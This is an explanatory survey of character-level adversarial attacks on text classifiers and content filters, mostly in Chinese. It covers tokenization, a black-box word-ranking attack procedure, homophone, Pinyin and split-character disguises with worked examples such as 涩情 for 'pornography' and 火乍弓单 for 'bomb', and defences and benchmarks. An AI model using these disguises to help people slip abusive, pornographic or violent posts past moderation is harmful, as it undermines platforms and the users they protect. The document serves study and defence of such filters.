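# Character-level adversarial attacks on Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Indic text

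## Writing systems, text encoding and how attacks are measured

A character-level adversarial attack changes a few characters of a text so that a language model makes a mistake but a person still reads the text correctly. The usual target is a classifier, a program that labels text, for example marking a product review "positive" or "negative" or a comment "toxic" or "harmless". Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example and the attacked model the victim model. Spammers and abusive posters disguise words to get past filters, and researchers build automatic attacks partly to find out how easily such disguises work. Most early methods relied on English spelling, but attackers can change other things in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and the Indic scripts.

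In a typical English example, *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) made six small changes to a film review that a classifier had rated 99.8% negative. The changes included "awful" to "aw ful" and "foolish" to "fo0lish", with a zero for the second "o". The classifier then rated the review 81.0% positive. A reader sees typing errors, but classifiers of this kind look up each word in a fixed dictionary, which has a vector (a list of numbers standing for the word) for "foolish" and none for "fo0lish". Every word without an entry gets the same "unknown" vector, so the criticism is lost from the input.

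In *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took the review 很不错呀，已经用了半个月了 ("very good, I've been using it for half a month") and replaced 很, "very", with 狠, "ruthless". The characters share their right-hand half and their pronunciation, *hěn*, so a Chinese reader takes 狠 for a typo and keeps reading. The classifier, however, changed its label from positive to negative. It processed the text one character at a time, and 狠 is an ordinary character with its own vector, presumably learned from sentences where it means "ruthless". Unlike the English misspelling, which removed a word from the input, the Chinese swap put in a different real word, so a check for invalid characters would not catch it.

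### Four kinds of script

Linguists sort scripts by the unit of language that a basic sign stands for. Comrie's *Writing Systems* explains that in an alphabet, such as the English one, that unit is the single speech sound. Chinese is logographic, meaning that a character stands for a morpheme, the smallest piece of language that has a meaning. 湖 ("lake") and 壶 ("pot") are different characters, but both are pronounced *hú*, so they are spelled the same in Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, which records only sound. Characters can also share components. 证 (*zhèng*, "to prove") contains 正 (*zhèng*, "straight"), which hints at the sound, and a left-hand component for speech, which hints at the meaning. Papers on attacks call any such component a radical. A character can therefore sound like some characters and look like others, and there are many to choose from. The Unicode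 Consortium, which maintains the world's standard for storing text, puts the total number of Chinese characters in the tens of thousands, with nearly 10,000 in everyday use across East Asia.

Korean is written in an alphabet, although it looks like Chinese. Its letters, the jamo, stand for consonants and vowels, and writers group them into square blocks of one syllable each. The block 한 (*han*) contains ㅎ (*h*), ㅏ (*a*) and ㄴ (*n*). Changing one letter changes the whole block, which matters a great deal if a model takes whole blocks as input and has no access to the letters inside them.

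Arabic script is mostly consonantal. Ordinary writing leaves out the short vowels, and readers supply them from context. For example, كتب can be *kataba*, "he wrote", or *kutub*, "books". Writers can add the vowels as diacritics, small marks above or below the letters. The letters also take different shapes at the start, middle and end of a word.

In Indic scripts such as Devanagari, which is used for Hindi, a basic letter stands for a consonant plus a default vowel, and an attached vowel sign replaces that vowel. For example, क is *ka*, कि is *ki* and कु is *ku*. Unlike Arabic vowel marks, which writers normally omit, these signs are required, so removing the sign from कि changes the syllable to *ka*. Two or more consonants with no vowel between them join into a conjunct, as in क्ष (*kṣa*).

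### Characters, code points and bytes

Unicode gives each character a number, called its code point, out of 1,114,112 available. The standard encodes characters and leaves their visible shapes, or glyphs, to fonts. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure* explains that, as a result, Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" have different code points even though they look identical, because they belong to different scripts. An Arabic letter has one basic code point for all its positional shapes, but the standard also keeps separate code points for the individual shapes, for compatibility with older systems.

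A single character to a reader may also be several code points. Such a unit is called a grapheme cluster and consists of a base character plus any marks attached to it. For example, कि is stored as a consonant followed by a vowel sign, although the font draws the sign on the left. A Korean block can be one code point or a sequence of jamo, and a fixed formula converts between the two. UTF-8, the common encoding, stores each code point in one to four bytes. Basic Latin letters take one byte, ordinary Arabic letters take two, and Devanagari, Korean blocks and most everyday Chinese characters take three.

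| What the reader sees | What the computer stores | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| o, altered to 0 | U+006F, altered to U+0030 | 1, then 1 |
| 很, altered to 狠 | U+5F88, altered to U+72E0 | 3, then 3 |
| 한 as one block | U+D55C | 3 |
| 한 as three jamo | U+1112, U+1161, U+11AB | 9 |
| كتب without vowel marks | 3 code points | 6 |
| كَتَبَ with vowel marks | 6 code points | 12 |
| कि | U+0915, U+093F | 6 |

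Two stored versions of 한 can look the same on screen but reach a model as different input. Normalisation converts such variants of the same text into one standard form before the model reads it. Unicode defines four standard forms. Roughly, two join characters with their marks where possible and two separate them. Any of the four would make both versions of 한 identical, but none would turn 狠 back into 很, which is a different character with a different meaning, or replace a Cyrillic "а" with a Latin one.

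### What a tokenizer does with an altered word

A tokenizer splits the stored text into units from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it. Each unit, or token, has a number and a vector. The size of these tokens strongly affects how much damage a changed character does.

As already described, a word tokenizer is fragile because one wrong letter makes the whole word unknown. A character tokenizer limits the damage to the altered character, though a character missing from the vocabulary is still unknown. Most current language models use subwords. The best-known subword method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary by starting from small symbols and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often side by side, until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. "Foolish" might be one token, while "fo0lish" might become "fo", "0" and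 "lish", none of which has much connection to the original meaning. A byte tokenizer works from the 256 possible byte values, so it can encode any text. Many subword tokenizers also use byte fallback, which spells out any character missing from the vocabulary as bytes.

Byte fallback fixes the weakness that "fo0lish" originally exploited, but it does not help against 狠, which is common enough to have its own token in any reasonable Chinese vocabulary and therefore looks like normal input.

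*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) isolated the tokenizer's effect by training fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, starting values and data sources but different tokenizers. Native speakers then altered 40 easy questions in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi (which uses Arabic script) in ways that real users might. Models with two unusual tokenizers were substantially more robust than those with standard subword tokenizers: ByT5, which reads bytes, and TokenMonster, which looks ahead and revises where it splits the text. The ByT5 model was more robust even though it trained on only about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 for the model with Google's Gemma-2 tokenizer. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and a byte token covers little text. Noise did more harm in the other languages than in English.

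Larger models are also vulnerable. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated typing errors based on each language's keyboard layout and tested 18 open models on them. The errors consistently lowered performance, most of all on reasoning and text generation, and generally did more harm in languages with little training data. Both of these studies used errors that people make by accident, whereas an attacker can choose the most damaging error.

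### The black-box search

In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's weights and can compute directly which words its answer depends on. A black-box attacker has only the outputs, as anyone does who uses a commercial service over the internet, and must find the weak points by asking. The procedure in *TextBugger* is typical, and most of the attacks on other scripts follow something close to it:

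1. Submit the original text and note the label and the model's confidence in it.
2. Remove each word in turn, resubmit, and record how far the confidence falls. Rank the words by that fall.
3. Take the top word and generate candidates. For "foolish" these include "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh" and "fo0lish", plus a near-synonym, "silly".
4. Submit the text with each candidate in place and keep the one that lowers the confidence most.
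5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise keep the alteration and go on to the next word, giving up when the words run out or the text has drifted too far from the original.

For long documents, Li and colleagues first submit each sentence alone, discard those whose label differs from the document's, and start with the sentence given the document's label with the highest confidence.

The quantity in step 2 is the importance score. Write $F_y(x)$ for the model's confidence in the original label $y$ on a text $x$ with words $w_1, \dots, w_m$. Then

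$$I(w_j) = F_y(w_1, \dots, w_m) - F_y(w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}, w_{j+1}, \dots, w_m).$$

Suppose a classifier is 0.90 confident that the Chinese review above is positive. Without 很 ("very") its confidence is 0.55, and without 已经 ("already") it is 0.88. The scores are 0.35 and 0.02, so the attack tries 很 first. (These confidences are invented for illustration.)

*Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) uses a variant that replaces the word with an "unknown" placeholder instead of deleting it, and subtracts the resulting confidence from 1 instead of from the original confidence. Subtracting from 1 doesn't change the ranking, because both 1 and the original confidence are constant within a text. Using a placeholder can matter, because Chinese has no spaces between words, so the neighbours of a deleted word may form a new word.

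An attack's success seems to depend mostly on which words it alters, judging by a white-box comparison in *TextBugger*. Altering a random 10% of the words in long film reviews fooled one neural classifier 0.8% of the time, while altering 6.9% of the words, chosen by importance, fooled it 86.7% of the time. In the black-box setting, attacks that rank words this way need many queries. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the widely used English word-swapping attack TextFooler, reports between two and eight queries per word of text, so a 200-word review takes between 400 and 1,600. Query limits make these attacks harder, and if a service returns only a label, without a confidence, the attacker can't compute the importance scores.

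*TextAttack* (2020) describes a software library that breaks every attack of this kind into four parts: a goal (change the label), a set of constraints (stay close to the original), a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method. The goal and search method carry over from English to other scripts almost unchanged. The transformation has to be new, because lists of keyboard neighbours or look-alike Latin letters don't help with a Chinese character such as 很. The constraints often have to be new too.

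### Success rate and perturbation rate

Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack makes the model's answer wrong. The cleanest version counts only texts that the model got right to begin with:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{texts right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{texts right before the attack}}.$$

If a model labels 90 of 100 texts correctly and an attack flips 63 of those, the success rate is 63/90, or 70%. Dividing by all 100 texts gives 63%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack, including the ten that were already wrong, gives 73%. Published definitions allow all three calculations. Liu, Cai and Qi skip the texts that the model already gets wrong. *Is BERT Really Robust?* divides the number of wrong predictions by the number of adversarial examples. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides the texts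 successfully attacked by the texts attempted. It also reports accuracy under attack, the share of texts that the model still labels correctly, which is 27% in this example. A gap of a few points between two papers may therefore come only from how they calculate the rate, and this effect is larger when the model was less accurate before the attack.

Perturbation rate measures how much of the text the attack had to change:

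$$\text{perturbation rate} = \frac{\text{characters (or words) changed}}{\text{characters (or words) in the text}}.$$

The attack changed one of the Chinese review's twelve characters, or 8.3%, not counting the comma. If a program divides the review into nine words, the same change affects 11.1% of them. Li and colleagues count words, while Liu, Zhang and colleagues count characters. The latter also average only over successful attacks, so their figure leaves out the texts that were hardest to attack. Comparisons between scripts are even less reliable, because one Chinese character represents far more of a sentence than one Latin letter does.

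The same measures are used to test defences. Spelling correction, also called input purification, restores altered characters before the text reaches the classifier. When Li and colleagues ran their altered comments through a Microsoft spelling checker, the success rate against Google's Perspective, a toxicity detector, fell from 60.1% to 35.6%. Adversarial training instead adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the model's training data. On film reviews, it cut the success rate against the classifier mentioned above from 86.7% to 11.6%. The second drop probably overstates how well the defence works, because it measures how many adversarial texts still fooled the retrained model, whereas an attacker would run a new search against it. Defenders also seldom have the attacker's texts to train on, as the paper acknowledges.

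### Why people have to read the results

Deleting 不 ("not") from 不好 ("bad") leaves 好 ("good"), so a classifier that then switches from negative to positive is correct. A script that only compares labels before and after the edit would still record a successful attack. Edits that change the meaning should not count as successes, so someone has to check for them.

Most attacks include an automatic check, in which a second neural model rates how similar the altered text is to the original. *TextBugger* requires a similarity of at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, and Liu, Cai and Qi require 0.9. Adding this requirement sharply cut the success rates in the latter study. Even when a text passes the check, people may not find it similar to the original. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports crowd workers' ratings of word swaps from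 four English attacks. TextFooler did best, but at most 24% of its swaps scored above "somewhat agree" for similarity. TextFooler's own paper reports success rates of 95.8% and higher, but much of that success seems to have come from changing what the text meant.

Misspellings have a better record than synonyms of preserving the label readers give a text. Li and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 500 altered and 500 untouched texts. The workers gave the altered texts their original label 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the untouched ones, and spotted only 30.1% of the inserted changes. The untouched texts make this result convincing because they show how often readers disagree with the original label anyway.

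For the Chinese attack, Liu, Zhang and colleagues asked 25 native speakers about 50 altered texts. Of these volunteers, 84% found the texts readable and 91% gave them the same label as the originals. These figures deserve less weight because the volunteers had the original next to each altered version. Someone who has just read 很 can easily recognise it behind 狠, but a moderator sees only the disguised post. Agreement on the label is also easy to reach for a review, because the remaining words often show whether the customer was happy. A stricter test would show only the altered text and ask readers to write down the words they think the writer meant.

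## Homophones and pinyin: disguised offensive Chinese

Mandarin has few syllables for its number of characters. A syllable consists of an optional opening consonant (the initial), the rest of the sound (the final) and a tone. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (Ji, Hu and Hu, 2026) lists 21 initials, 39 finals and four tones, which could make more than 3,000 combinations, but most never occur. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* counts about 1,298 syllables, or 418 ignoring tone, for 3,500 common characters and about 13,000 in all. Dutch has more than 12,000 syllables, according to *Masked Syllable Priming Effects in Word and Picture Naming in Chinese*. On average, nearly three common Chinese characters share each syllable and tone, and more than eight share each syllable without tone. Some syllables have many more characters,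 such as *jiā*, which has over 20, including 家 ("family"), 加 ("plus") and 佳 ("good").

Most people type Chinese by entering Pinyin, such as "jia", and picking a character from a list. A wrong pick produces a typo that sounds right. Liu and colleagues argue that such typos are so common that native speakers can understand a text with wrong characters as long as the sound is correct or close. Readers probably rely heavily on context to do this. When a character is shown alone, Mandarin speakers are bad at judging whether it has any homophones. In *Native and non-native lexical processing in Mandarin*, they wrongly answered yes 61.5% of the time for one group of characters that have none, while English speakers make the equivalent mistake less than 2% of the time.

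### From 色情 to "se qing"

Any Chinese content filter would look for the word 色情 (*sèqíng*, "pornography"), so someone advertising pornography can write 涩情 instead. The character 涩, which means "astringent", is also pronounced *sè*. The result makes no sense as written, but a reader who says it aloud hears the intended word.

A filter that searches for 色情 does not match 涩情. A word-level model probably has no entry for 涩情, and a subword tokenizer may need two tokens for it where 色情 needed one. A character-level model receives an ordinary character, as it did when 狠 replaced 很. The code points of 色 and 涩 (U+8272 and U+6DA9) carry no information about pronunciation, so the input does not show that the two words sound the same. Unless its designers add Pinyin to the input, a model can learn the pronunciations only from its training data.

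Writing "se qing" replaces the characters with Pinyin. The tokenizer might split it into "se", "q" and "ing", fragments that appear mostly in European languages in its training data. The spelling keeps the sound but loses the tone and the meaning that the characters carried, so "qing" could also be 请 ("please") or 轻 ("light"). A typing error, as in "se qign", is even harder to detect, since "qign" isn't a Pinyin syllable and a program that looks for Pinyin would miss it too.

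### Kinds of sound replacement

Attackers can use near-homophones as well as exact ones. Liu and colleagues' attack program also swaps nasal endings (*an/ang*, *en/eng*, *in/ing*) and three pairs of initials (*z/zh*, *c/ch*, *s/sh*), and later work uses similar rules. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces these confusions to regional accents and adds *n/l*, which makes 男 (*nán*, "male") interchangeable with 蓝 (*lán*, "blue"). The 色情 examples in this table are constructed for illustration.

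| Replacement | Example | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Same syllable and tone | 色情 → 涩情 | An ordinary character that doesn't fit |
| Same syllable, different tone | 垃圾 (*lājī*, "rubbish") → 辣鸡 (*làjī*, "spicy chicken") | Ordinary characters that make a plausible phrase |
| Different nasal ending | 色情 → 色琴 (*sèqín*, "colour zither") | An ordinary character whose Pinyin also differs |
| Different initial | 色情 → 社情 (*shèqíng*, "social conditions") | A real word, possibly a single token |
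| Full Pinyin | 色情 → "se qing" | Several Latin fragments |
| Pinyin with a typing error | 色情 → "se qign" | Latin fragments that spell no valid syllable |
| Pinyin initials | 杀人 (*shā rén*, "kill someone") → "SR" | One or two tokens with many possible meanings |
| Numeral | 死 (*sǐ*, "die") → 4 (*sì*) | A number |

Looser matching gives an attacker more options but makes a defender flag more innocent words by mistake. A filter that treats 社情 as a disguise for 色情 will also flag government notices about public opinion. Latin letters can be ambiguous too. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) points out that "SR" can also stand for 生日 ("birthday"), and that "da ren" can be 打人 ("beat someone") or 大人 ("grown-up"). Often only the surrounding words show which meaning is intended. In an example that a language model wrote for *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), the speaker boasts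 of winning a lot this week on "jianada28". The first part is pinyin for "Canada", and the talk of luck and winnings suggests gambling even to someone who doesn't know the game.

A disguised phrase can combine numerals with characters. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 全价4万 ("full price 40,000"), which stands for 全家死完 ("whole family dead"). To decode it, a model has to read the digit as a sound and ignore its value.

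### How much the disguise hurts a classifier

For *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 4,582 posts from an existing Chinese dataset, half of them offensive, and replaced 30% of the characters in each post with homophones from a dictionary. For example, 太贱 ("too despicable") became 肽键 ("peptide bond"), which is also pronounced *tàijiàn*. In a second version, they replaced words with emoji. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and three smaller open models that they had fine-tuned on COLD, a collection of labelled offensive and harmless Chinese sentences. They also tested COLDetector, an older classifier based on BERT.

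The scores are macro F1. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged posts that really are offensive, and recall $R$ is the share of offensive posts that the model flags. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 averages the F1 for offensive posts with the F1 for harmless ones. Guessing at random would score about 0.5 here. With instructions in Chinese, the results were:

| Model | Original posts | Homophones | Emoji |
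|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |

Homophones lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.069 and the other models' scores by 0.022 to 0.043. Emoji lowered scores more than homophones did for the three small language models, and less for GPT-4o and COLDetector. These drops are modest, and GPT-4o scored higher on disguised posts than any other model did on the originals. However, Xiao and colleagues replaced whatever words their dictionary contained. An attacker who used importance scores to choose the words whose replacement lowers the score most would presumably cause larger drops.

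A simple list of swearwords suffered far more, with its score falling from 0.300 to 0.003. (The second figure can't be a macro F1, because a filter that flags nothing would get 0.33 on a balanced set. It probably covers only the offensive class.)

The prompt mattered about as much as the disguise. Each model received instructions in Chinese or English, along with the post itself, its Pinyin, or both. On plain text, every model did better with Chinese instructions than with English ones. Under English instructions, GPT-4o's score fell more with emoji (0.143) than with homophones (0.055), the reverse of the order under Chinese instructions.

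Giving a model only the Pinyin should completely remove a homophone disguise, since the original and disguised posts sound the same. The three open models scored exactly the same on both versions, but only between 0.613 and 0.637, which was never better than their scores on the disguised characters and usually worse. Discarding the characters removed more useful information than the disguise had. GPT-4o's Pinyin-only scores unexpectedly differed between the two versions, by 0.018 with Chinese instructions and 0.029 with English ones. If the inputs were identical, this is random variation between runs, and a drop of 0.069 is a less precise estimate than it looks.

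Giving the model both characters and Pinyin is more promising. In Xiao and colleagues' results, this raised GPT-4o's score on homophones from 0.727 to 0.741 with Chinese instructions and from 0.709 to 0.719 with English ones, although they write that it lowered every model's score. On the original posts, GPT-4o's score fell. Guo and colleagues later tested the approach on real disguised comments and found larger gains. F1 for offensive comments rose from 0.597 to 0.651 for GPT-4o and from 0.627 to 0.668 for Qwen2.5-32B, with only two or three extra false alarms each.

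### Training on disguised sentences

A more ambitious defence is adversarial training. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, built a dataset called HED-COLD from 10,000 COLD sentences, as follows:

1. Look up each word in Google's typing software and keep up to three of the alternatives that it offers, to imitate the slips that people make when typing. (The software also supports typing by character shape, so some of these may be look-alikes.)
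2. Substitute the alternatives. 废物 (*fèiwù*, "loser") became 飞舞 (*fēiwǔ*, "flutter"), and 蠢猪 (*chǔnzhū*, "stupid pig") became 春竹 (*chūnzhú*, "spring bamboo").
3. Rearrange the clauses of the sentence for variety.
4. Discard results that a neural model rates below 0.6 for similarity to the original.

They call their method "homophone-aware pretraining", although it fine-tunes models that are already pretrained. The model first judges and interprets an original sentence, then learns to give the same judgment and interpretation for the disguised version. The final classifier outputs only a label, offensive or not. The training data combined 25,726 original sentences with 7,000 disguised ones, while the comparison models trained only on the originals.

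| Model | Accuracy on COLD, without and with the method | Accuracy on HED-COLD, without and with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3%, 82.1% | 52.4%, 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5%, 82.7% | 72.3%, 85.8% |
| BERT | 81.5%, 82.2% | 80.7%, 82.8% |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 82.4%, 83.8% | 81.4%, 83.7% |

The paper emphasises F1, which rose from 0.653 to 0.876 for Qwen2.5-7B on HED-COLD, but those two scores don't seem comparable. A classifier's errors are the positives it misses plus its false alarms, so accuracy $A$, precision and recall together determine what share of the texts counts as positive:

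$$p = \frac{1-A}{R/P + 1 - 2R}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, this gives about 40% without the method and 60% with it, on the same test set. One F1 score therefore appears to be for offensive texts and the other for harmless texts, a problem that accuracy avoids.

The method clearly improved the Qwen models' accuracy, but mostly for reasons unrelated to homophones. The disguise had lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by only 1.2 points, and the method raised its accuracy on undisguised text by 9.2. Even without homophone substitutions in the extra training data, the model reached 80.2% on HED-COLD, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on them. The Qwen models also started well below BERT, a much older and smaller model, which suggests that their original fine-tuning had gone badly. BERT and RoBERTa, which started with reasonable accuracy, gained about two points on disguised sentences.

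Wu and colleagues also tested their models on the ToxiCloakCN posts, whose homophones come from a different dictionary. They report that Mistral's score on the homophone version rose from 0.547 to 0.718. But Xiao and colleagues had measured 0.669 for Mistral with the same training set and prompt, so the real gain may be closer to 0.05 than to 0.17. The four models that both papers tested gained between 0.036 and 0.076 over Xiao and colleagues' scores. This is still decent evidence that training on one list of substitutions helps with another, at least when both lists come from dictionaries.

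### Known and newly invented homophones

A classifier can give the right label without working out what the writer meant. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o correctly called a post offensive but couldn't explain the disguised insult, which a human annotator reconstructed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked models to restore the original word. Its dataset, HomoP-CN, contains 365 homophones that people used on the Chinese platforms Weibo and Tieba, such as 鸭梨 (*yālí*, "pear") for 压力 (*yālì*, "pressure"). For each, the researchers also invented four new versions by replacing one or both characters, with or without a change of tone.

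| Version | Example | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real homophone | 鸭梨 (*yālí*) | 5.2% | 21.6% | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| One character replaced, same sound | 鸭黎 (*yālí*) | 2.5% | 9.9% | 42.2% | 63.6% |
| Both replaced, same sound | 鸦黎 (*yālí*) | 3.0% | 6.0% | 33.7% | 51.5% |
| One replaced, tone changed | 鸭莉 (*yālì*) | 2.2% | 8.2% | 38.6% | 53.7% |
| Both replaced, tone changed | 讶利 (*yàlì*) | 1.1% | 1.9% | 34.5% | 37.0% |

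The third row is the most informative. 鸭梨 and 鸦黎 sound identical, so a model that worked purely from sound would restore both equally often. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four, restored 83.3% of the real homophones and 51.5% of the invented ones. It had presumably memorised many of the real pairs, though it could still work out about half of the invented ones. A human baseline would help, since 鸦黎 on its own might puzzle a native speaker too.

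A sentence of context raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the real homophones from 83.3% to 89.6% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 21.6% to 29.3%. Adding Pinyin to the context didn't help any of the models. Worked examples of human reasoning helped most, bringing Qwen2.5-7B to 40.0%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples made three of the four models slightly worse. In one such failure, a model split 非珠牛, a disguise for 非主流 ("non-mainstream"), in the wrong place and arrived at 非洲鼓 ("African drum").

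Because DeepSeek wrote the context sentences, Ma and colleagues also tested the models on 100 real Weibo sentences containing ten of the homophones. With the worked examples, DeepSeek-R1 restored 99% and o3-mini 93%. The small models did worse on real sentences than on artificial ones. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, restored 64% on the real sentences and 80% on the artificial ones.

Large models seem to have more trouble applying their knowledge of Chinese pronunciation than recalling it. Ji, Hu and Hu asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, which of two characters was a homophone of a third. It chose correctly 98.4% of the time when the wrong option differed in initial, final and tone, but only 72.7% of the time when it differed in tone alone, where guessing would give 50%. Confusion about tone shouldn't matter much for undoing disguises, because many of them change the tone anyway. *Phun-Bench*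 (2026) includes a task in which models must recover four-character idioms after homophones have replaced all four characters. Ji and colleagues summarise its results as showing that models remember pronunciations correctly but can't use them as flexibly as people do.

### Disguises that people really use

Chinese internet users rely heavily on sound to disguise what they write. Respondents in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a study of censorship on Chinese social media, considered satire, Pinyin initials and homophones the most effective ways to get a post past censors. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) documents how customers disguise complaints in online reviews. The phrase in its title merges *bù hǎo* ("not good") into *bào* ("newspaper"). The rules described so far don't cover such mergers, since they replace one character with one other. Mergers are also hard to undo.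 Ma and colleagues found that neither small model could restore any homophone shorter than the original, such as 酱紫 (*jiàngzǐ*) for 这样子 (*zhè yàngzi*, "like this"), and the two large models also did worst on these.

Guo and colleagues argue that matching Pinyin by rule produces disguises that are too simple and predictable. They collected 500 real comments, half of them offensive, from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Every comment contained a sound-based replacement. The best of the seven models they tested, o3-mini, had a recall of 0.544, so it missed 114 of the 250 offensive comments. Replacements with other characters were the hardest to detect, with Qwen2.5-32B scoring an F1 of 0.528 on these and 0.832 on replacements with Latin letters. In one example, 大厦避风了 ("the building is sheltered from the wind") stands for an insult meaning "this idiot has gone crazy". Using step-by-step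 reasoning, GPT-4o detected no offensive homophones and classified the sentence as harmless.

This failure rate is much higher than dictionary substitutions would suggest, but it's unclear how much of it the disguise caused, because there were no undisguised versions of the same comments for comparison. Some might have been hard to classify anyway. The harmless half of the collection contains the same kind of wordplay, such as 李姐 (*lǐjiě*, "Miss Li") for 理解 (*lǐjiě*, "understand"), so a filter that flagged every homophone would flag all of it too.

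The RedNote comments also provide the best evidence that people can read these disguises. Three native speakers labelled them independently, without seeing an original, and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Guo and colleagues had removed comments that were unclear without context. The evidence for the artificial datasets is weaker. Reviewers judged that about 96% of a HED-COLD sample kept its meaning and tone, but they saw each disguise next to the original, as did the volunteers in the study by Liu and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues chose the 30% replacement rate because higher rates made sentences hard to understand, but only two annotators checked the results, on a handful of examples.

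Instead of training on examples, a detector can search by sound to find new substitutions. The method in *Breaking the Cloak!* compares every stretch of a text with a list of toxic words, ignoring tone and allowing for the accent confusions above. A language model then checks whether the toxic word fits the sentence better than the original text. New homophones are as easy to match as old ones, provided that the toxic word is on the list. The matching step alone would also turn 干净 (*gānjìng*, "clean") into 杠精 (*gàngjīng*, "troll"), so the method relies on the language model to reject such false matches. Because it only compares words of equal length, it can't find mergers like 酱紫.

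## Look-alike and split characters: the Argot attack

A filter that compares words by sound can miss characters that have been split into their parts. To get 炸弹 (*zhàdàn*, "bomb") past such a filter, someone can type 火乍弓单. The result is pronounced *huǒ zhà gōng dān*, which means nothing, but it looks like 炸弹 with extra space inside each character.

### How characters come apart

Most Chinese characters consist of two or more components in a fixed layout. 炸 has 火 ("fire") on the left and 乍 (*zhà*) on the right, and 弹 has 弓 ("bow") on the left and 单 (*dān*) on the right. Other characters stack their components, such as 想 (*xiǎng*, "think"), which has 相 above 心. In a semi-enclosed character, one component wraps around part of another, as in 超 (*chāo*, "exceed"), where the last stroke of 走 runs underneath 召. A component can also surround another completely, like the box in 国 (*guó*, "country").

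Chinese on a screen usually runs from left to right, so typing 炸 as 火乍 leaves each half where it was. Typing 想 as 相心 moves the bottom half up to the right, and the reader has to rebuild the character. For this reason Argot, an attack program that Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Argot* (2020) and Liu and colleagues later extended, splits only left-right and semi-enclosed characters. The halves also have to exist as separate characters. All four parts of 炸弹 do, but the left side of 打 (*dǎ*, "hit") is 扌, a narrow form of 手 ("hand") that nobody writes alone, so a person splitting 打 has to use something similar, such as 才.

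A model that looks up whole words has no entry for 火乍弓单. A character-level model receives four common characters, of which only 火 has much to do with explosions. Normalisation doesn't help, because Unicode has no formula for splitting Chinese characters, as it does for Korean blocks. It treats 炸 as a single unit with no link to 火 or 乍. A defender could write a program that joins neighbouring characters whenever they form another character, but it would also turn 女子 ("woman") into 好 ("good").

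Splitting also makes the perturbation rate ambiguous. If the attack splits both characters of 炸弹 in a ten-character message, it alters 20% of the original characters. But the resulting message has twelve characters, and four of them, or 33%, are new.

The other kind of visual disguise replaces a character with one that looks similar. 赌博 (*dǔbó*, "gambling") can become 堵搏, which combines "block" with "wrestle". The left half of each character changes, from 贝 to 土 in the first and from 十 to 扌 in the second. The right half, which hints at the sound, stays the same, and the pronunciation is still *dǔbó*. The same thing happened when 狠 replaced 很. A Pinyin search would therefore catch 堵搏 but miss 火乍弓单. The look-alike and homophone categories also overlap, so a success attributed to shape in a study may be partly due to sound, at least for a human reader.

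### How Argot finds a look-alike

English attacks can list their look-alikes by hand, since there are only a few pairs such as "o" and "0". With thousands of Chinese characters, Argot has to search for them:

1. Decompose the character into its components, using an open-source tool.
2. Make new combinations by replacing one component with any other, deleting one, or adding one.
3. Keep only the combinations that form a real character.
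4. Compare a picture of each surviving character with a picture of the original, and return the most similar.

For 赌, which consists of 贝 and 者, some of the results would be:

| Change to 赌 | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace 贝 with 土 | 堵 (*dǔ*, "block") |
| Replace 贝 with 目 | 睹 (*dǔ*, "see") |
| Replace 贝 with 犭 | 猪 (*zhū*, "pig") |
| Replace 者 with 反 | 贩 (*fàn*, "sell") |
| Delete 贝 | 者 (*zhě*, "person who") |

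Step 3 is necessary because an invented Chinese character has no code point, so nobody can type it or feed it to a model. Attackers don't face this limit in English, where they can invent misspellings from existing letters.

Step 4 uses a Siamese network, which is two identical copies of an image-recognition network. Each copy turns one picture into a vector, and the program converts the distance between the vectors into a similarity score. The researchers trained it on 16,008 pairs of similar characters from an open collection. To the eye, 睹 is the closest match in the table, since 目 looks a lot like 贝, so Argot might well substitute 睹 where a person would write 堵. The search can miss good candidates. 未 (*wèi*, "not yet") and 末 (*mò*, "end") differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer, so a program that exchanges whole components may never substitute one for the other.

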